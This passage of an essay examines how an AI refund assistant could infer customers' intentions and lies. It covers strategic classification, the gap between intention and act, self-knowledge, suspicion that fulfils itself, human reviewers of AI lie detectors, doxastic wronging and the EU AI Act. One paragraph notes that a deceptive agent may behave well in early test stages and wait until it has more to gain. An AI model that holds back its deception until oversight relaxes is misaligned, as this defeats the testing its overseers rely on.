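| Share of liars flagged | 70% | 20% |
| Share of honest customers flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of lying if flagged | 11% | 3% |
| Chance of lying if cleared | 2% | 6% |

A flagged customer is now less likely to be lying than a cleared one, because liars now avoid the warning signs more carefully than honest people do. The assistant will still report an 11% chance of lying for flagged customers and 2% for cleared ones. If more people learn that refunds are easy and the share of liars rises to 15%, about 17% of cleared customers will be lying.

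Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, which is also the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They assume that people change what a classifier can observe about them whenever they gain more than they lose by doing so, and they design the classifier to anticipate these changes. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight later tested this approach in a large field experiment in Kenya, using decision rules based on how people use their phones. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to fake did better than standard ones, and the one-way gate in the square worked for the same reason.

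A shop can also inspect a random sample of kettles every month and recalculate both probabilities. Anomaly detection may help it notice that messages have changed, but only inspections will reveal who was lying. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages of increasing possible harm and comparing several kinds of evidence. Their advice is for agents under one organisation's control and leaves out adversaries. With adversaries, success in an early stage is weaker evidence, because a deceiver may wait until it has more to gain.

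### From an intention to an act

Even a correct reading of someone's intention doesn't establish whether she will act on it. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found that intentions explained 28% of the variation in behaviour. In studies of health behaviours such as exercise and cancer screening, typically 53% of people who intended to act did so, and 93% of those who didn't intend to act did not.

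By these figures, an observer who is 90% sure that someone intends to start exercising should put the chance that she will at only about 48% (0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.07). The observer can be much more confident that a person with no such intention won't start.

Intentions might correlate with behaviour because people intend to do what they already do out of habit. To test whether intentions cause behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So changing intentions does change behaviour, but by less. Across 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had decided when, where and how to act. To predict whether someone will act, an observer should therefore look for a plan as well as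 an intention.

The 53% should not be applied to every intention, because exercise is hard to keep up and most people would find it easier to accept a refund. The gap probably matters most for serious acts that few people commit. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported in 1993 that most of the students they surveyed had fantasised about killing someone. A fantasy is weaker than an intention, but a machine that detected these fantasies perfectly and treated them as forecasts of murder would be wrong about nearly everyone who had them.

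Another reason to treat an intention differently from an act is that someone who intends to do wrong can still change her mind, and an observer that punishes her for the intention takes that chance away. The customer who lied about her kettle has already acted, but asking for a photograph of the fault may be enough to deter a customer who is still wondering whether to lie.

### The person's own word

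People are not especially good at forecasting their own behaviour. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 83% said they would do so themselves, but only 43% did. They overestimated in both cases, but their predictions about their peers were much more accurate than their predictions about themselves.

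This doesn't mean a machine should overrule people about what they think and feel now. If a woman says she is angry, we normally take her word without asking for evidence, a practice philosophers call first-person authority. Donald Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker at all without presuming that she generally knows what she means. Richard Moran gives a different reason in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A person asked what she intends usually answers by considering what to do, and her answer can settle the matter. If the shop asks our customer whether she will send the kettle back, she may decide only when asked, in which case she had no earlier intention for the assistant to discover.

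The strongest evidence that people lack self-knowledge concerns the causes of their choices. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described how shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. They knew which pair they had chosen, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all wrongly denied that position could have affected them.

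A later experiment cast doubt on even that kind of knowledge. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes citing features that only that face had. This shows how readily people invent reasons, though someone with a weak preference between two strangers has little to remember. People would probably notice more often if the choice mattered to them.

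Other people sometimes judge a person more accurately than she judges herself. Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them with their results on laboratory tests. People were more accurate than their friends about their own traits such as anxiety, but their friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity. A reasonable default, then, is to give someone's word the most weight on her present feelings and beliefs, less on her character, and even less on why she acts as she does or what she will do next year.

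First-person authority also depends on the customer being sincere. She knows better than anyone whether she believes the kettle works, which is why she can lie about it. If the assistant has flagged her and she denies lying, the shop learns almost nothing from the denial, since honest and dishonest customers would both deny it. To settle the question, the shop needs evidence independent of both her word and the prediction, such as an engineer's report.

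Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is not depressed, and a machine predicts that she is. Missing serious depression could do great harm and another gentle question would do little, so even a modest probability of depression justifies asking again. Treating her as depressed against her word would require a much higher probability. The doctor would also do better to ask how she has been sleeping than to tell her the prediction, because hearing it might affect her answer.

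### When a reading changes the person

In 1977 Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid asked men to talk by telephone to women they had never met. They first showed each man a photograph they had chosen, supposedly of his partner. Judges who heard only the woman's half of a conversation rated her as more sociable if the man had seen a photograph of an attractive woman. The women did not know about the photographs, so they must have been responding to how the men spoke to them.

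Suspicion can work the same way. Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky (2003) had 52 people question 52 suspects about a mock theft, after leading some of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty. These interrogators asked more questions that presumed guilt and pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. People who then listened to recordings judged the suspects they had questioned to be more defensive and somewhat more likely to be guilty.

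A refund assistant could do this to thousands of people. It flags an honest customer and switches to a colder tone. She replies curtly, and it counts her reply as further evidence of dishonesty. If the shop later trains the assistant on these conversations, it will learn that flagged customers are curt. To prevent this, the shop could have the assistant ask some unflagged customers the same questions, in the same words, without hinting at suspicion to either group.

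In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations and concluded that self-fulfilling effects exist but are usually small. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mostly because the expectations are accurate. But a teacher has a year to correct a first impression of a pupil, while a customer may get only one conversation.

Telling people what they seem to feel can also change how they see themselves. If a warm and confident assistant tells a tired man that he sounds angry with his boss, he may start to wonder whether he is. He could soon find reasons for being angry, much as people defended choices they had not made. If he then agrees, the assistant will record its guess as correct. Asking him how he feels before offering an interpretation would give better evidence.

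### How people respond to a machine's verdict

Many organisations plan to have a person review the machine's verdicts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026) tested what such a reviewer adds. Each of 373 participants read ten statements, half of them deceptive, about experiences such as a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

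On average, participants' ratings were 19 points more trusting than the AI's when it judged a statement deceptive, and 5 points less trusting when it judged one truthful. The more confident the AI was, the more their ratings differed from its own, especially when it judged a statement deceptive. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

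Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale. If participants ignored the AI and left every slider near the middle, their ratings would also be furthest from its most confident predictions. If they ignored it and tended to believe people, their ratings would be furthest from its confident predictions of lying. But participants did not ignore the AI altogether, because their ratings separated lies from truths much better with the accurate AI than with the other one.

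| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Participants who saw its verdicts | 0.76 | 0.57 |

These figures are the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) incorrectly reports them as the percentage of correct verdicts. Setionago also notes that participants had no incentive to be accurate and saw only text.

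The reviewers made the accurate AI worse and did not significantly improve the inaccurate one. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which a classifier alone was right 69% of the time, but letting people adjust or overrule it brought accuracy back to chance.

Yet the reluctance that hurt participants in the experiment could be sensible in the shop. If 5% of customers lie, a detector that correctly classifies 89% of both liars and honest people would still be wrong about 70% of the customers it flags as liars.

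People do not always resist a machine's judgment. In another study that Loconte and colleagues summarise, participants who chose to see an algorithm's prediction followed its accusations more often than those who had no choice. People may also accept harsh verdicts more easily when no person has to make the accusation. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that experts were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh decision if they believed that an AI had made it rather than a person.

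A shop could ask an employee to judge the messages before seeing the assistant's verdict, so that the assistant can't influence the employee's judgment. If the employee and the assistant disagree, the shop could call in a second employee. But their agreement adds little evidence if the employee is no better at detecting lies than the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review. In that case, if the two make their mistakes independently and both suspect a customer, the probability that she is lying rises only from 11% to 13%.

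### Whether a prediction can wrong someone

If the shop questions an honest customer politely, pays her in full and never mentions its suspicions, she loses only a minute of her time. Some philosophers think the shop may still have wronged her by what it believed about her, which they call doxastic wronging.

Rima Basu has argued since 2018 that a person can need more evidence before she may believe something about someone else if a mistake would be morally worse. Basu discusses the case of the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a party at a club in Washington when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other Black men in the building were staff, so the statistics supported her guess. Basu thinks the woman still wronged Franklin by what she believed, not only by telling him to fetch her coat.

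Berislav Marušić and Stephen White (2018) locate the wrong in how the belief treats the person it is about, drawing on Strawson's idea of the objective attitude. Suppose a man promises his sister that he will stop drinking. She could treat the promise as evidence, to be weighed alongside how often people like him relapse, or she could take his word and regard what he does as up to him. If she only weighs the evidence, he may reasonably feel that she has failed to treat him as someone who can make a promise, even if her forecast is accurate.

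Georgi Gardiner objected in 2018 that beliefs of the kind Basu worries about usually go beyond the evidence, so they already fail ordinary standards of reasoning. On her view, a belief only needs to be well supported by the evidence. David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that doxastic wrongdoing exists, and think that apparent cases involve some other wrong, such as an insulting action. It would also be odd if the sister had to deceive herself about her brother's chances to treat him well. She could expect a relapse, hide the spare keys to her car and still hold him to his promise.

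The dispute mostly concerns people who believe something outright. An assistant that reports an 11% chance of lying has not concluded that the customer is a liar, and it may not have beliefs at all. But a manager who reads "flagged" as "liar" does form such a belief, even though eight in nine flagged people are not lying, and both sides could criticise him for it. A shop can also take the complaint seriously without settling the philosophy, by counting the insult as part of the harm of a false alarm. This raises the threshold, most of all for people who face the same suspicion everywhere they go.

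### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of prediction about people. The first ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, this ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company may not use such a system to track whether its call-centre staff sound angry, but the ban does not stop it from tracking whether its customers do.

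The second covers systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. The refund assistant judges a claim that a customer has already made, so it probably falls outside this ban.

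The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk, but it does not ban lie detectors as such. The guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data. An employer could therefore use software that infers distress from what its staff write without breaching that ban, even though words often reveal more about a person's feelings than their face does.
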